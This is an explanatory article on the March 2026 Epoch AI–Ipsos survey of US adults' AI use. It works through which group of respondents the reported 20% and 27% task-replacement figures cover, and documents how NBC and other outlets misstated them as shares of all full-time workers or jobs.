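# How the April 2026 Epoch AI–Ipsos survey on AI and job tasks was reported and interpreted

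## March 2026: what the survey asked and what it found

The Epoch AI/Ipsos National AI Usage Survey is a poll about how adults in the United States use artificial intelligence (AI). Ipsos interviewed 2,021 people online in early March 2026, and Epoch AI published its analysis on 9 April. Most of the questions were about which AI services people had used in the past week, how often, for what purposes, and who paid. Two were about changes in people's own jobs. In response to one, 20% said that an AI service now did parts of their job that they used to do themselves. Ipsos put this question only to employed people who had used AI in the past week, so the 20% is not a share of everyone with a job. The press reported it as one in five full-time workers.

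Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on the development and use of AI. According to its *AI adoption and use*, the institute runs its own polls partly because there is little reliable information about who uses AI tools and how, even though hundreds of millions of people now have them. Ipsos, which conducted the interviews, was founded in 1975 and is one of the world's largest polling and market research companies, with nearly 20,000 employees.

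### The panel and the margin of error

The respondents belong to KnowledgePanel, a group of people who have agreed to take Ipsos surveys online. It has about 60,000 members, according to Ipsos' *Panel Book* (2026). The panel is probability-based, which means that Ipsos recruits members by random sampling and does not take volunteers. *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025), an Ipsos memorandum, describes the procedure. Ipsos draws addresses at random from the US Postal Service's residential list, with extra draws among households that join less often or drop out sooner, such as Hispanic households and those with young adults. It writes to these addresses, encloses a dollar, and telephones some of the households that do not reply. It gives households without internet access a tablet and a data plan. For each survey, Ipsos selects members so that the sample already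 resembles the adult population before any further correction.

How participants are recruited matters more for a survey about AI than for most surveys. A 2011 study by DiSogra and colleagues, which Ipsos cites in the memorandum, found that people who sign themselves up for online panels tend to be early adopters of new products. A sample with too many early adopters would overstate the use of AI. Ipsos sells access to KnowledgePanel, so it has an interest in such findings, but some of the evidence is independent. Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2011) gave the same questionnaire to two probability samples, one from KnowledgePanel, and to seven samples of volunteers. The probability samples came closer to known facts about the population, such as the share of people with a passport.

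After the interviews, Ipsos weighted the answers, counting some respondents as slightly more than one person and others as slightly less. It did this to match the sample to the adult population on gender by age, race and ethnicity, region, metropolitan status, education, household income, 2024 vote and party identification. These characteristics are listed in the topline, which contains the wording of every question and the results (Ipsos, 2026). The demographic targets came from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey. Ipsos did not weight by employment or occupation, so the weights do not guarantee that the sample has the right number of workers or the right mix of jobs. Ipsos conducted the survey only in English, which leaves out adults who could have answered only in another language.

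Ipsos gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.2 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If Ipsos repeated the survey many times with new samples of the same size, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 2.2 points of the true figure for all adults. The margin includes a design effect of 1.02, which means that weighting made the results about 2% more variable than those of a simple random sample. It applies only to questions that Ipsos asked all 2,021 people. The margin is wider for smaller groups, but Ipsos doesn't say by how much. The usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the group's size. For a share of 20% among 719 people, the group that matters most here, the margin is about 3 points either way.

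Polls can be wrong for reasons other than sampling error. In a later analysis of how many people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, Epoch AI pointed out that people may misremember or misclassify their AI use, and that those who answer surveys may differ from those who do not in ways that weighting does not correct. To catch careless answers, the March survey included an invented service, "Clarity AI", in its list of AI services. Epoch AI dropped the 25 respondents who said they had used or subscribed to it. Ipsos still lists these answers in its topline, so the groups in Epoch AI's analysis may be a few people smaller than those in the topline.

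The published field dates differ. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) lists 3–5 March, the Ipsos topline lists 3–6 March, and one version of the Ipsos press release, *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), lists 3–6 April.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is a piece of work, such as reading a contract or drafting a letter. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. A paralegal may read contracts, draft letters, call clients and keep files. If an AI service takes over the first drafts of the letters, the paralegal still has a job, but the job has changed.

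Task replacement, which Epoch AI calls task automation, means that AI now does a task that the worker used to do. A new AI-enabled task, which Epoch AI calls task augmentation, is work that a person would not have done without AI. Economists usually use "augmentation" more broadly, to cover any technology that makes workers more productive, including at tasks they were already doing. Job displacement is the loss of a whole job, or of a hire that an employer would otherwise have made, because of AI.

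Task replacement can lead to job displacement, but it doesn't have to. If AI saves each of five colleagues a fifth of the week, their employer may decide that four people are enough, or may keep all five and have them do other work or produce more. Epoch AI makes the same distinction in *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a report on a later survey, noting that replacing tasks does not necessarily displace workers. The March survey could hardly have detected job displacement, because only employed respondents were asked about changes at work. This excluded anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still looking for another. The survey also had no way to count hires that employers never made.

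Two other measures often appear alongside task replacement. The workplace adoption rate is the share of workers who use AI for their job within a stated period, such as the past week. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it, so a highly exposed occupation may have a low adoption rate. A person can also use AI at work every day, to check spelling or look things up, without handing over any task they would describe as part of their job.

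### The two questions and their answers

Each percentage in the survey is a share of a group of respondents, called its base. Two filters determined the base for the two questions about work.

Ipsos first asked all respondents which AI services they had used in the past week. ChatGPT was the most used (31% of all adults), ahead of Google Gemini (21%) and Microsoft Copilot (11%). Of the 2,021 respondents, 1,032 count as AI users. This category is broad and may include some people whose only contact with AI that week was a search summary, since 47% of Gemini users said they had seen an AI-generated summary at the top of ordinary Google search results.

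The second filter was employment. Of the 1,032 AI users, 719 were employed, and they are the base for both questions. The published questionnaire has no question about employment, so Ipsos probably used its profile data on panel members. Epoch AI did this for a later wave of the poll, counting respondents as employed if their panel profile showed that they worked full time or part time. The base therefore appears to include both groups, and Ipsos doesn't report separate results for them in the topline.

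On task replacement, Ipsos asked, "Are there parts of your job that you used to do yourself ... that an ..." (BZS12 in the topline). Of the employed AI users, 20% answered yes, 74% answered no, and 6% were not sure. On new tasks, Ipsos asked, "Have you started doing new tasks at work ... that you wouldn't have done without ..." (BZS13). On this question, 15% answered yes, 79% answered no, and 6% were not sure. Fewer than one person in 200 skipped either question. About 144 people reported task replacement and about 108 reported new tasks.

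The phrase "parts of your job" could mean any amount of work, so a person who lets AI summarize one report a month could truthfully answer yes, as could a person who has handed over half of the working week. Ipsos did not ask how many hours the change had saved, what the worker did with them, or when the change took place. It is also unclear how much of a task AI has to complete before it "does" that task, and some respondents may have been thinking of drafts that they still correct line by line. The question covers only work that respondents used to do themselves, so a task that moved from a colleague or a contractor to AI would not count. Epoch AI did not ask about that kind of change until July.

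The gap between 20% and 15% is probably more than chance. The same people answered both questions, so the standard error of the difference depends on how many said yes to both. It would be largest if nobody did, and even then it would be about 2.2 points, less than half of the five-point gap. However, the gap is in the number of people, and the answers don't measure amounts of work. One new task may take up more or less of a person's week than several small ones that AI has taken over.

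In its press release of 13 April, Ipsos accurately described the 20% as one in five employed AI users. It summarized the other result more loosely, saying that 15% had taken on "new responsibilities enabled by AI", although the question was only about new tasks. A responsibility suggests something lasting that an employer expects of a worker, while a worker may do a new task only once or without the employer expecting it.

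### Epoch AI's 27% and 21%

Epoch AI's report of 9 April, *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), gives higher figures. It says AI has replaced some existing tasks for 27% and led to new ones for 21%. Both sets of figures come from the same answers, but Epoch AI calculated these as percentages of a smaller group.

Ipsos asked the 719 employed AI users how they had used AI in the past week. 46% said mostly for personal matters, 26% mostly for work, and 25% about equally for both, while 2% were not sure. Epoch AI kept only the people who had used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes. These are the employed AI work users, and there are 373 of them in the topline.

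Both pairs of figures are correct. People who use AI largely for work are more likely to have given it some of that work, so the percentage is higher when mainly personal users are left out. Among the 373 work users, 27%, or about 101 people, said that AI now did parts of their job. Among all 719 employed AI users, 20%, or about 144 people, said so. The other 43 or so were therefore among the 346 who were not work users, and make up about 12% of that group. The same subtraction for new AI-enabled tasks leaves about 30 people, or 9%. These counts are approximate because the percentages are weighted and the bases are not, and because Epoch AI had removed a few respondents.

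Almost a third of the people who reported task replacement were outside the group that used AI substantially for work. One possible explanation is that someone who uses AI mostly at home can still use it for one recurring task at work. Another is that the question about personal and work use covered a single week, while the question about parts of the job had no time limit. The 51% figure that Ipsos gives in its press release for people using AI "at least partly" for work is probably too low, because people who use AI mostly for personal purposes may well use it partly for work.

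Epoch AI also reported that most of the 27% who had existing tasks replaced had not taken on any new AI-enabled tasks, and that nearly half of the 21% who had taken on new tasks had not had any existing ones replaced. These figures imply that about 10% to 14% of employed AI work users reported both changes, and somewhat more than a third reported at least one. Most of this group therefore reported neither, even though it used AI most for work.

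Epoch AI's example of task automation is an employee having AI summarize a document they would ordinarily have read. Its example of task augmentation is a worker using AI for a data analysis that would ordinarily require knowing how to code. Both examples come from Epoch AI, not from respondents, and the institute states that it did not collect detailed examples of specific tasks. The same data analysis would count as augmentation for a worker who cannot code but as automation for a colleague who used to write the code by hand.

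Half of the employed people who used AI for work relied on their own subscription or on free access, a third used a service their employer provided, and 11% used both. Workers may therefore have made some of the change in tasks without any decision by their employers. But among employed AI users, 76% of those with an employer's subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes, compared with 58% of those who paid for themselves and 38% of those on free versions. Epoch AI leaves open whether employers increase work use by supplying the tools or workers who already depend on AI ask for better access.

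### From employed AI users to all workers

Converting the 20% into a share of all workers requires knowing how many people in the March sample had a job. Neither the topline nor Epoch AI's report gives that number or a separate figure for full-time workers. In a July survey from the same panel, 1,106 of the 1,747 adults in the sample, or 63%, were employed (Ipsos, 2026). If the same share of the 2,021 people in the March sample had jobs, there would be about 1,280 workers. The 719 employed AI users would then be about 56% of workers, and 20% of that is about 11% of all workers.

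So roughly one worker in nine, and not one in five, reported task replacement. The corresponding estimate for new AI-enabled tasks is about 8%.

| Group | Number of people | Task replacement | New AI-enabled tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed AI work users | 373 | 27% | 21% |
| All employed AI users | 719 | 20% | 15% |
| All workers (estimate) | about 1,280 | about 11% | about 8% |

This is an unweighted estimate, and it counts people who did not use AI that week as "no". Both features could change the result. The July figure of 63% uses a fairly wide definition of employment. The screening questions in the July questionnaire (Ipsos, 2026) covered the self-employed as well as employees, full time and part time. If the profile data behind the March survey used a narrower definition, the sample contained fewer workers and the share who reported task replacement was higher. The effect is modest,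 since the estimate would be about 13% if 55% of the sample were employed. The figure of 1,280 also looks plausible because it implies that about 57% of the people who had not used AI had a job, compared with 70% of the AI users. One would expect a gap in that direction if retired people use AI less.

How people who had not used AI that week are counted could matter more. Some of them may use it every other week or may have been on vacation, and a few would have reported task replacement if Ipsos had asked them. Every 5% of this group who would have done so adds about 2 points to the estimate for all workers. The estimate would reach 20% only if people who had not used AI that week reported task replacement as often as those who had, which is hard to believe.

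### How much people used AI

Most AI use was light and for simple purposes. Among AI users, 34% had used an AI service on only one day of the past week, 49% on two to five days, and 16% nearly every day. On their day of heaviest use, 62% did one or two quick tasks, 32% used AI multiple times, and 6% used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily throughout the day. Looking up information or getting recommendations was by far the most common purpose (80% had done so at some point), and only 9% had ever used an AI system that completed tasks autonomously.

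All these percentages are of the 1,032 AI users, who include retired people, students and others without a job. Employed people may well have used AI more, but the Ipsos topline does not show them separately. Still, at least about 45% of employed AI users did no more than one or two quick tasks on their heaviest day, because about 640 AI users were in that group and only 313 AI users were not employed. Only about 62 people relied on AI heavily on any day that week, while about 144 said that AI now did parts of their job, so more than half of those 144 were not heavy users even on their heaviest day.

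## 9 April 2026: the NBC News report and the claim of labor-market restructuring

NBC News published an exclusive report on the survey on 9 April, the day Epoch AI released its analysis. NBC reported that AI had taken over parts of the jobs of 20% of full-time workers. The summary below the headline mentioned that respondents had used AI in the previous week, but only in connection with the 15% who had started doing new tasks. Both figures are shares of the same 719 employed AI users, but a reader would have taken the 20% for a share of all full-time workers and the 15% for a share of recent AI users.

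The mismatch makes task replacement look more common, relative to new tasks, than it was. If 20% of all workers had given tasks to AI, and 15% of the roughly 56% who used AI that week had gained new ones, the second group would be about 8% of all workers. Replacement would then be more than twice as common as new tasks. With the same base for both figures, the ratio is four to three.

The phrase "full-time workers" does not come from the published documents. The Ipsos topline and Epoch AI's report refer to employed people, as does the Ipsos press release, which came out four days after the NBC report. NBC's percentages match the topline, not the 27% and 21% that Epoch AI gave for employed AI work users.

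### Olsson, Miailhe and Araujo

Caroline Falkman Olsson, a researcher at Epoch AI, told NBC that in people's accounts of their own AI use "we do see augmentation and automation effects", but she did not rank the two effects or say how fast either was growing. *One in five American workers see job tasks replaced by automation*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai, includes the same remark and reports that she thought the changing nature of work needed more detailed study.

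Nicolas Miailhe told NBC that when one in five workers say AI already replaces parts of their job, "we can start talking about labor market restructuring happening in ...". He added that replacement "seems to be outpacing augmentation" and that the window for policy to shape the change was "probably closing faster than most governments realize". *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work*, an article by Wilkins on the website Futurism, repeats both statements and credits them to NBC.

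NBC misspelled Nicolas Miailhe's first name as "Nicholas", and the Techstrong.ai article describes him as an expert at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative. According to *Nicolas Miailhe*, the OECD's profile of him as an outside expert, he co-founded and runs PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that evaluates the safety of advanced AI systems, and in 2014 he started The Future Society, an AI policy think tank. GPAI, the OECD and several other international bodies have appointed him as an expert, but this does not make him their spokesman. He specializes in AI policy and safety rather than labor economics.

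Renan Araujo, director of programs at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that one in 12 Americans had used an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. NBC also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of job losses, which did not come from the survey.

### Displacement and reinstatement

Miailhe did not explain in these statements how replaced tasks would restructure the labor market. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) presents a model that could explain it, in which firms assign each task in production to people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. This is called the displacement effect, though people who lose tasks do not necessarily lose their jobs. The opposite is the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

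Automation also has a productivity effect. A firm automates a task because this is cheaper, and lower costs allow it to sell more. It then needs more of everything that goes into the product, including the work that people still do. In a simple version of the model, every task accounts for the same share of total spending, and the three effects fit in one equation:

wage bill = s × Y

Here, s is the share of tasks that people perform and Y is the value of output. The wage bill is everything that employers pay their workers. Displacement lowers s, reinstatement raises it, and higher productivity raises Y.

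Miailhe's argument is fairly strong under this model. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The balance had therefore been moving against workers long before ChatGPT. If AI now takes over tasks faster than it creates them, it continues that trend and extends it to office work that earlier machines could not do. Changes in tasks would also come before changes in jobs, because a firm has to learn what AI can do before it can reorganize its staff. A survey about tasks might therefore detect the restructuring before employment statistics did. Since laws and training programs take years to set up, a government that waits for the statistics may act too late.

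Each step needs support, however, and the March survey supports some much better than others.

### How many workers, and how fast

The argument starts from one in five workers, but the survey points to about one in nine (11%). The lower figure weakens the argument for readers persuaded by the size of the share, but does not refute it. US employment is roughly 160 million, so 11% would still be more than 17 million people. Miailhe named no threshold at which restructuring begins, and there is no obvious reason to set it at 20% rather than 11%.

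The claims about pace are a bigger problem, because "real time", "outpacing" and "closing faster" all describe a rate of change. Ipsos measured the share at one point in time and did not ask when respondents had handed over their tasks. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 40 months before the survey. If the share had risen steadily from zero since then, it would have grown by half a percentage point a month. The result would also be 20% if most of these people had handed over their tasks in 2024 and few had done so since, or if half had done so in the winter before the survey. Only the last case would fit the idea of a rapidly closing window.

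Repeating the question would help, but the percentage would still be hard to interpret because its base includes only people who used AI in the past week. Suppose a second survey of the same size found 900 employed AI users instead of 719, and 170 of them reported task replacement instead of 144. Replacement would have spread, but the percentage would have fallen from 20% to 19% because many of the new users had not yet given AI any of their work. Measuring replacement as a share of all workers would avoid this problem.

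In October 2026 Epoch AI began a monthly poll that will ask the same core questions each time, which is the kind of data needed to support a claim about pace. The institute has reworded several questions since the March and July polls and warns that this may affect the answers, so March is an uncertain starting point for a trend.

The speed of automation may determine how much harm it does. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI makes existing production cheaper and new products worth developing. When the gain in efficiency arrives all at once, paid hours of work fall by 4.6% immediately. When the same gain is spread over seven years, which Esposito and Zhang consider closer to how firms have adopted AI, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. The difference arises because existing products take time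 to expand. If they could expand instantly, total hours would not fall at all. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show that a count of replaced tasks reveals little about jobs when the speed of automation is unknown.

### From tasks to jobs and pay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people perform 60% of all tasks. AI takes over 2 percentage points of these, and new tasks for people add 1.5 points, the same four-to-three ratio as in the survey. The share that people perform falls to 59.5%, and if output stays the same, the total wage bill falls by about 0.8%. But if cheaper production raises output by 0.9%, the wage bill ends up slightly higher than before, even though replacement outpaced new tasks.

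The outcome can also be worse than the task count suggests. If AI does a task only slightly more cheaply than the worker did, output hardly grows and little makes up for the lost work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the same opposing effects: firms need fewer workers for the tasks they automate, while higher productivity increases output. It adds that new tasks can offset the loss and may even expand employment. Which effect is larger depends on how much AI reduces costs and how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and Ipsos didn't ask about either.

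Even if the change in the wage bill were known, it would not show what happens to jobs, because the wage bill is pay multiplied by hours. Employers could respond to lower demand for labor by hiring fewer people, cutting hours or raising pay more slowly. The effect on an individual also depends on which part of the job AI takes over, and a yes to the question about replacement doesn't show which part that is. An accountant who no longer has to type in receipts can spend more time on tax advice, for which clients pay more. If AI gives the tax advice and the accountant is left with the receipts, more people could do the job, and its pay would probably fall.

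In March, employers were probably also still unaware of some of the replacement, since half of those who used AI for work did so without their employer's tools. A worker who saves an hour this way may do other work, produce more, or take a longer break. An employer who does not know about the saved hour has no reason to cut staff because of it, though that may change once managers find out.

### Whether replacement was outpacing augmentation

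Miailhe's comparison of replacement with augmentation rests on the gap between 20% and 15%. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation for this gap. The standard error of the difference is

√((a + b − 2c − (a − b)²) / n)

where a and b are the shares who said yes to each question, c is the share who said yes to both, and n is the number of people. With no overlap between the two groups, c is zero and the result is the upper limit of 2.2 points. But at least 37 or so of the employed AI work users reported both changes, about 5% of the 719, which lowers the standard error to about 1.9 points.

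Ipsos rounds its percentages to whole numbers, so the gap could be anything from 4 to 6 points. Even 4 points is slightly more than two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. The "not sure" answers add some doubt, because about 43 people gave this answer to each question and the gap is only about 36 people. But they would close the gap only if nearly all of those unsure about new tasks had taken some on and hardly any of those unsure about replacement had experienced it. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that more employed AI users had experienced task replacement than had taken on new AI-enabled tasks.

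This comparison is of people, though, not amounts of work. One worker might have spent five minutes a week reading a newsletter that AI now summarizes, while another now does ten hours a week of data analysis that she could not have done before. The survey counts them equally, as one person with a replaced task and one with a new task, but the new work takes 120 times as much time as the replaced work did. Because people with replaced tasks outnumbered those with new ones by only four to three, the two amounts of work would be equal if the average person with new tasks spent a third more time on them than the average person with replaced tasks had saved. The difference could just as well go the other way, with people losing hours of old tasks and gaining a few minutes of new ones.

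It is also doubtful whether the 15% measures reinstatement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense. They define new tasks as ones that are new to the economy and in which people have an advantage over machines, whereas Ipsos asked about tasks that were new to the respondent. For example, a marketing manager who used to send sales figures to an analyst and now has AI analyze them can truthfully report a new task. In the economists' model, AI has displaced the analyst from an existing task, and no new one has appeared. Some of the 15% may therefore count as replacement, which would make Miailhe's case stronger than his own numbers do.

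The comparison is also flawed because neither question covered augmentation in the economists' broader sense, which includes help with tasks that people already do. More than 60% of the employed AI work users reported neither change, and AI presumably helped most of them with work they still considered their own. If so, about twice as many people in this group had AI's help without either change as had given up a task to it, and augmentation in this broader sense was well ahead of replacement in March.

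The verb "outpacing" again implies a rate, which the two percentages don't measure. They are totals built up over an unknown period, and the larger one isn't necessarily growing faster. New tasks may well come later, since a worker can hand over a familiar chore on the first day but needs time to discover what else AI makes possible.

### The claim as an early warning

Miailhe hedged his claim, saying that people "can start talking" about restructuring, that replacement "seems" to be ahead, and that the window is "probably" closing. This wording suits a warning better than a finding. Even without the one-in-five figure and the comparison with new tasks, the warning still holds if many workers have already let AI take over something they used to do, if such changes could add up to changes in employment, and if policy is slow. The survey supports the first of these points, and the other two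 are plausible. In its report, Epoch AI similarly expects the wider effects on the workforce to come from an accumulation of changes in how individuals work.

The lack of a visible effect on employment in early 2026 is at most weak evidence against such a warning. Esposito and Zhang examined job creation and job losses through the first quarter of the year, when Ipsos conducted the survey. They found no relationship between either measure and an industry's exposure to language models, at either established or new employers. Their model predicts this result when firms adopt AI gradually, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

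Esposito and Zhang's historical evidence, however, suggests caution about early signals, because job losses linked to automation appeared years before any sizable offsetting gains. They compared US industries by their exposure to automation, as measured by patents. By 1982, in an industry with exposure one standard deviation above average, employment at established firms had fallen behind by about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, with almost no offsetting gain at newer firms. By 1998, the estimated gain at newer firms had grown to about 6%, but its margin of error is so wide that Esposito and Zhang call the later recovery only suggestive. Across the whole economy, firms that first hired workers in 1978 or later provided 42% of payroll jobs by 1998.

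The March survey may similarly have missed some new work. Ipsos asked people about changes in their own work, so it could record a new task within an existing job but not jobs at companies that had yet to be founded. Someone whose whole job exists because of AI might also have answered no to both questions, having never done the work any other way. An early surplus of replaced tasks would therefore be expected both if AI is going to destroy more work than it creates and if the new work is just slower to appear. A government could reasonably prepare for the first possibility, for example by collecting better data or planning support for people who lose their jobs, but the survey gives it little reason to assume that this possibility is the more likely one.

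### The agent figure

Araujo's statement that one in 12 Americans had used an AI agent contains the same kind of mistake as the 20% figure. One in 12 is about 8%, which is also the figure in the Techstrong.ai article. In the topline, Ipsos reports that 9% had used "an AI system that autonomously completed tasks", but only the 1,032 people who had used AI in the past week answered this question. That is about 93 people, or 4.6% of all 2,021 respondents. If 8% is the better figure for AI users, the share of all adults is about 4%. Between one in 22 and one in 25 adults had therefore used an agent, roughly half as many as Araujo said.

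The difference between 8% and 9% probably comes from the few invalid responses that Epoch AI removed. Careless respondents who tick many boxes would inflate a rare answer like this one more than a common one.

The question also covered any past use of an agent, so the 4% to 5% includes people who had tried one only once. It leaves out people who had used an agent but no AI service in the week of the survey, though there were probably few of them. Some respondents may not have known whether what they used was an agent, since the questionnaire described agents only briefly.

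The corrected figure also implies that at least a third of the people who reported task replacement had never knowingly used an agent. About 144 people reported replacement, but only about 93 reported ever using an agent, and some of those had no job. The people who had replaced tasks without an agent had probably handed over part of their job to an ordinary chatbot or an AI feature in an office program, which they still had to instruct each time.

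## April to June 2026: how other outlets retold the result

Outlets that covered the survey after NBC could cite either NBC's figure of 20% of full-time workers or Epoch AI's 27%, which applies only to employed people who use AI for work. Most cited the 20%. Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026), published on 14 April, names Epoch AI as its source, although Epoch AI's report contains neither the 20% figure nor the phrase "full-time workers". On 13 April, Ipsos had correctly described the 20% as a share of employed AI users, but this had little effect on the coverage. Econostrum's *The Real Impact of AI on Work* (2026) applied the figure to full-time workers on 16 April. McCann's *Study Finds 1 in 5 Workers Say AI Has Replaced Part* (2026), published by the workplace technology site UC Today, did the same on 29 May and described the data as new, although the interviews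 had taken place twelve weeks earlier.

HRreview's *One in five workers say AI has replaced parts of their job*, an undated article on a British site for personnel managers, also uses the phrase "full-time workers". It shares several other phrases with McCann's article, such as "replaced elements of their job", and makes many of the same points. Probably one article drew on the other or both drew on a common source, so their agreement is only weak evidence for the claims they share.

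Epoch AI's report cites a Pew Research Center finding from October 2025 that roughly one in five US workers used AI on the job at all. That might have made editors suspicious of the claim that one in five had handed part of their job to AI by March. For the claim to be true, nearly all of those users would have had to hand over part of their job, or AI use at work would have had to grow a great deal in a few months. Epoch AI warns that the two surveys are not directly comparable, but the similar figures were a reason to check which group of respondents the percentage described.

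### Outlets that used the 27%

Few outlets accurately described the group that the 27% figure covers, which takes a long clause to define. The Washington Informer, a newspaper in Washington, D.C., came close with "workers who rely on AI for job-related tasks". *Has AI Started Doing Part of Your Job Yet?*, an item on the website of the radio station 106.3 The Fox, refers to Americans who use AI at work. Both descriptions are slightly too broad, because they include people who use AI occasionally at work but mostly at home, and task replacement was less common among mainly personal users. Still, a reader of either article would know that the figure does not cover all workers.

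Other outlets mixed up the two figures. Political Bytes' *20 Percent Say AI Has Taken Over Parts of Their Job* (2026) gives 20% in the headline, without saying which group it covers, and 27% in the text. The line under the headline attributes the 27% to employed AI users, but the correct figure for that group is 20%. 106.3 The Fox links to a story from the television station KXAN whose web address contains the same headline, so both retellings probably come from one news report. Political Bytes, which calls itself an AI-powered newsroom, also describes how progressives and conservatives responded to the survey but names no one who did.

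CoinGeek, a site about digital currencies, wrote that 27% "of those surveyed" had seen AI replace some of their tasks, but that percentage applies to a smaller group of respondents. It represents about 101 people, whereas 27% of all 2,021 respondents would be about 546. CoinGeek also reported that 38% of employed AI users use free tools, but 38% is the share of free-tier users who used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes. The same paragraph includes the corresponding figures for people with their own subscriptions (58%) and those with subscriptions from their employers (76%). The three figures add up to 172%, so they cannot be shares of one group.

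*Research finds AI has already automated job tasks* (Reid, 2026) uses three different bases for the result, all of them wrong. The headline says one in five US workers, the opening says 27% of workers, and a later paragraph says 27% of those who used AI. The last would be about 279 people, nearly three times the actual number, because many AI users have no job or use AI mainly at home.

### From workers to jobs and roles

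A full-time worker usually has one job, so a share of workers easily turns into a share of jobs, but the verb "replace" then changes the meaning completely. In Wilkins' headline for Futurism, AI has replaced work "for 20 Percent of Jobs". Readers can still correctly take this to mean some of the work in each of those jobs, and the article itself refers to parts of jobs. AINewsWire, a service that distributes promotional material to investors, used the headline *Survey Says AI Has Replaced 20% of Full-Time Roles in the US*, which can't be read that way. The text below it says only that AI handles "certain aspects" of people's work, then moves on to a technology company and its stock ticker.

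Newsworthy's *Survey Shows AI Replaces 20% of Full-Time Roles in U.S.* (2026) rewrites that press release and repeats its mistake. The Pink Times' *AI Takes Over 20% of Jobs* also leaves tasks out of its headline, although its text again describes workers losing parts of their jobs. In each case the error is in the headline, and many people read only the headline.

AI cannot literally have replaced a fifth of full-time roles. More than 130 million Americans work full time, so a fifth would be over 26 million jobs, more than three times the number of people unemployed in early 2026. Also, everyone who answered the question about task replacement had a job, so none of them could have been reporting that AI had replaced it.

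Metodo Viral's *20% of full-time workers in the U.S. say AI is already part*, a post on a marketing blog, lists tasks that respondents had supposedly given to AI, such as screening data and answering customers, and the fields where this was most common, including law and finance. Epoch AI did not collect detailed examples of tasks, and Ipsos' topline has no results by industry.

| Date (2026) | Source | Figure | Stated base | Framing |
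|---|---|---|---|---|
| By about 11 April | The Washington Informer | 27% | Workers who rely on AI for job-related tasks | Jobs redefined, not eliminated |
| 11 April | Political Bytes | 20% in headline, 27% in text | None in headline; employed people who use AI at work in text | Dispute over regulation |
| About 12 April | Wilkins | 20% | "Jobs" in headline; full-time workers in text | Displacement ahead, but doubts about AI's performance |
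| 14 April | Allwork.Space | 20% | Full-time workers | Wide but light use |
| 14 April | Reid | 20% and 27% | US workers; people who used AI | AI takes tasks and adds work |
| 16 April | Econostrum | 20% | Full-time workers | AI eliminates jobs and creates opportunities |
| 16 April | AINewsWire | 20% | "Full-Time Roles" in headline; full-time employees in text | AI has replaced roles |
| 16 April | Newsworthy | 20% | The same as AINewsWire | The same, with advice to employers |
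| 29 May | McCann | 20% | Full-time workers | AI absorbs parts of jobs, not positions |
| Undated | HRreview | 20% | Full-time workers | Tasks reshaped without employers' oversight |
| Undated | 106.3 The Fox | 27% | Americans who use AI at work | Question to listeners |
| Undated | CoinGeek | 27% | "Those surveyed" | AI as a mainstream work tool |
| Undated | The Pink Times | 20% | "Jobs" in headline; full-time workers in text | AI is coming for jobs |
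| Undated | Metodo Viral | 20% | Full-time workers | Work already transformed |

The figure for AI agents changed in a similar way. Econostrum, The Pink Times and Metodo Viral reported that 8% of AI users had used an agent in the past week, but Ipsos had asked whether people had ever used one. In the same paragraph, Econostrum quoted Araujo's "One in 12 Americans" without mentioning that 8% of AI users is only about half as many people.

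### Chores, opportunities and new roles

Reporters also described the new AI-enabled tasks differently. Wilkins called them "chores", The Washington Informer called them responsibilities, and Econostrum treated them as opportunities. Metodo Viral turned them into entirely new roles, such as fine-tuning language models. All these descriptions go beyond the survey question, which was only about new tasks. A yes answer doesn't show whether the worker welcomed the task or was paid more for it.

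Nearly half of those with new tasks had not had any existing ones replaced, and Reid drew the more specific conclusion that AI had created more work for them. That may be true, but a worker who gains a task may also drop another for reasons unrelated to AI, or finish the old ones faster with its help. Reid supports the point with research by ActivTrak, a company that sells software for monitoring work on computers. ActivTrak compared the digital activity of 164,000 workers in the 180 days before and after they began using AI, and found that activity intensified in nearly every category. This is better evidence of a heavier workload than the Ipsos question. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same period, and people may turn to AI when they are getting busier.

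### The reading that AI changes jobs without eliminating them

Several outlets drew a calmer conclusion than Miailhe's claim of restructuring. The Washington Informer put it most clearly, describing the findings as a snapshot of jobs being "redefined at the task level rather than eliminated outright". Epoch AI had written that the results show how AI is reshaping work at the task level, and the newspaper added "rather than eliminated outright". It also contrasted the accumulated individual changes that Epoch AI expects with "a single disruptive moment", which Epoch AI had not mentioned.

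HRreview wrote that tasks were being "reshaped, not replaced entirely", and that AI was embedded in tasks rather than transforming entire roles. According to McCann, AI appeared to be absorbing small parts of jobs, especially routine administrative ones, and not whole positions. Econostrum sometimes came close to this view but differed on the main point, writing that AI "isn't just eliminating jobs", which assumes that AI is eliminating some. The survey doesn't support that either.

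The survey does show that AI is changing some jobs. At least 5% of employed AI users reported both kinds of change, so at most about 30% reported at least one. That is up to about 17% of all workers, based on the earlier estimate of how many people in the sample had a job. This is a substantial minority, but the phrase "jobs are being redefined" suggests a more widespread change.

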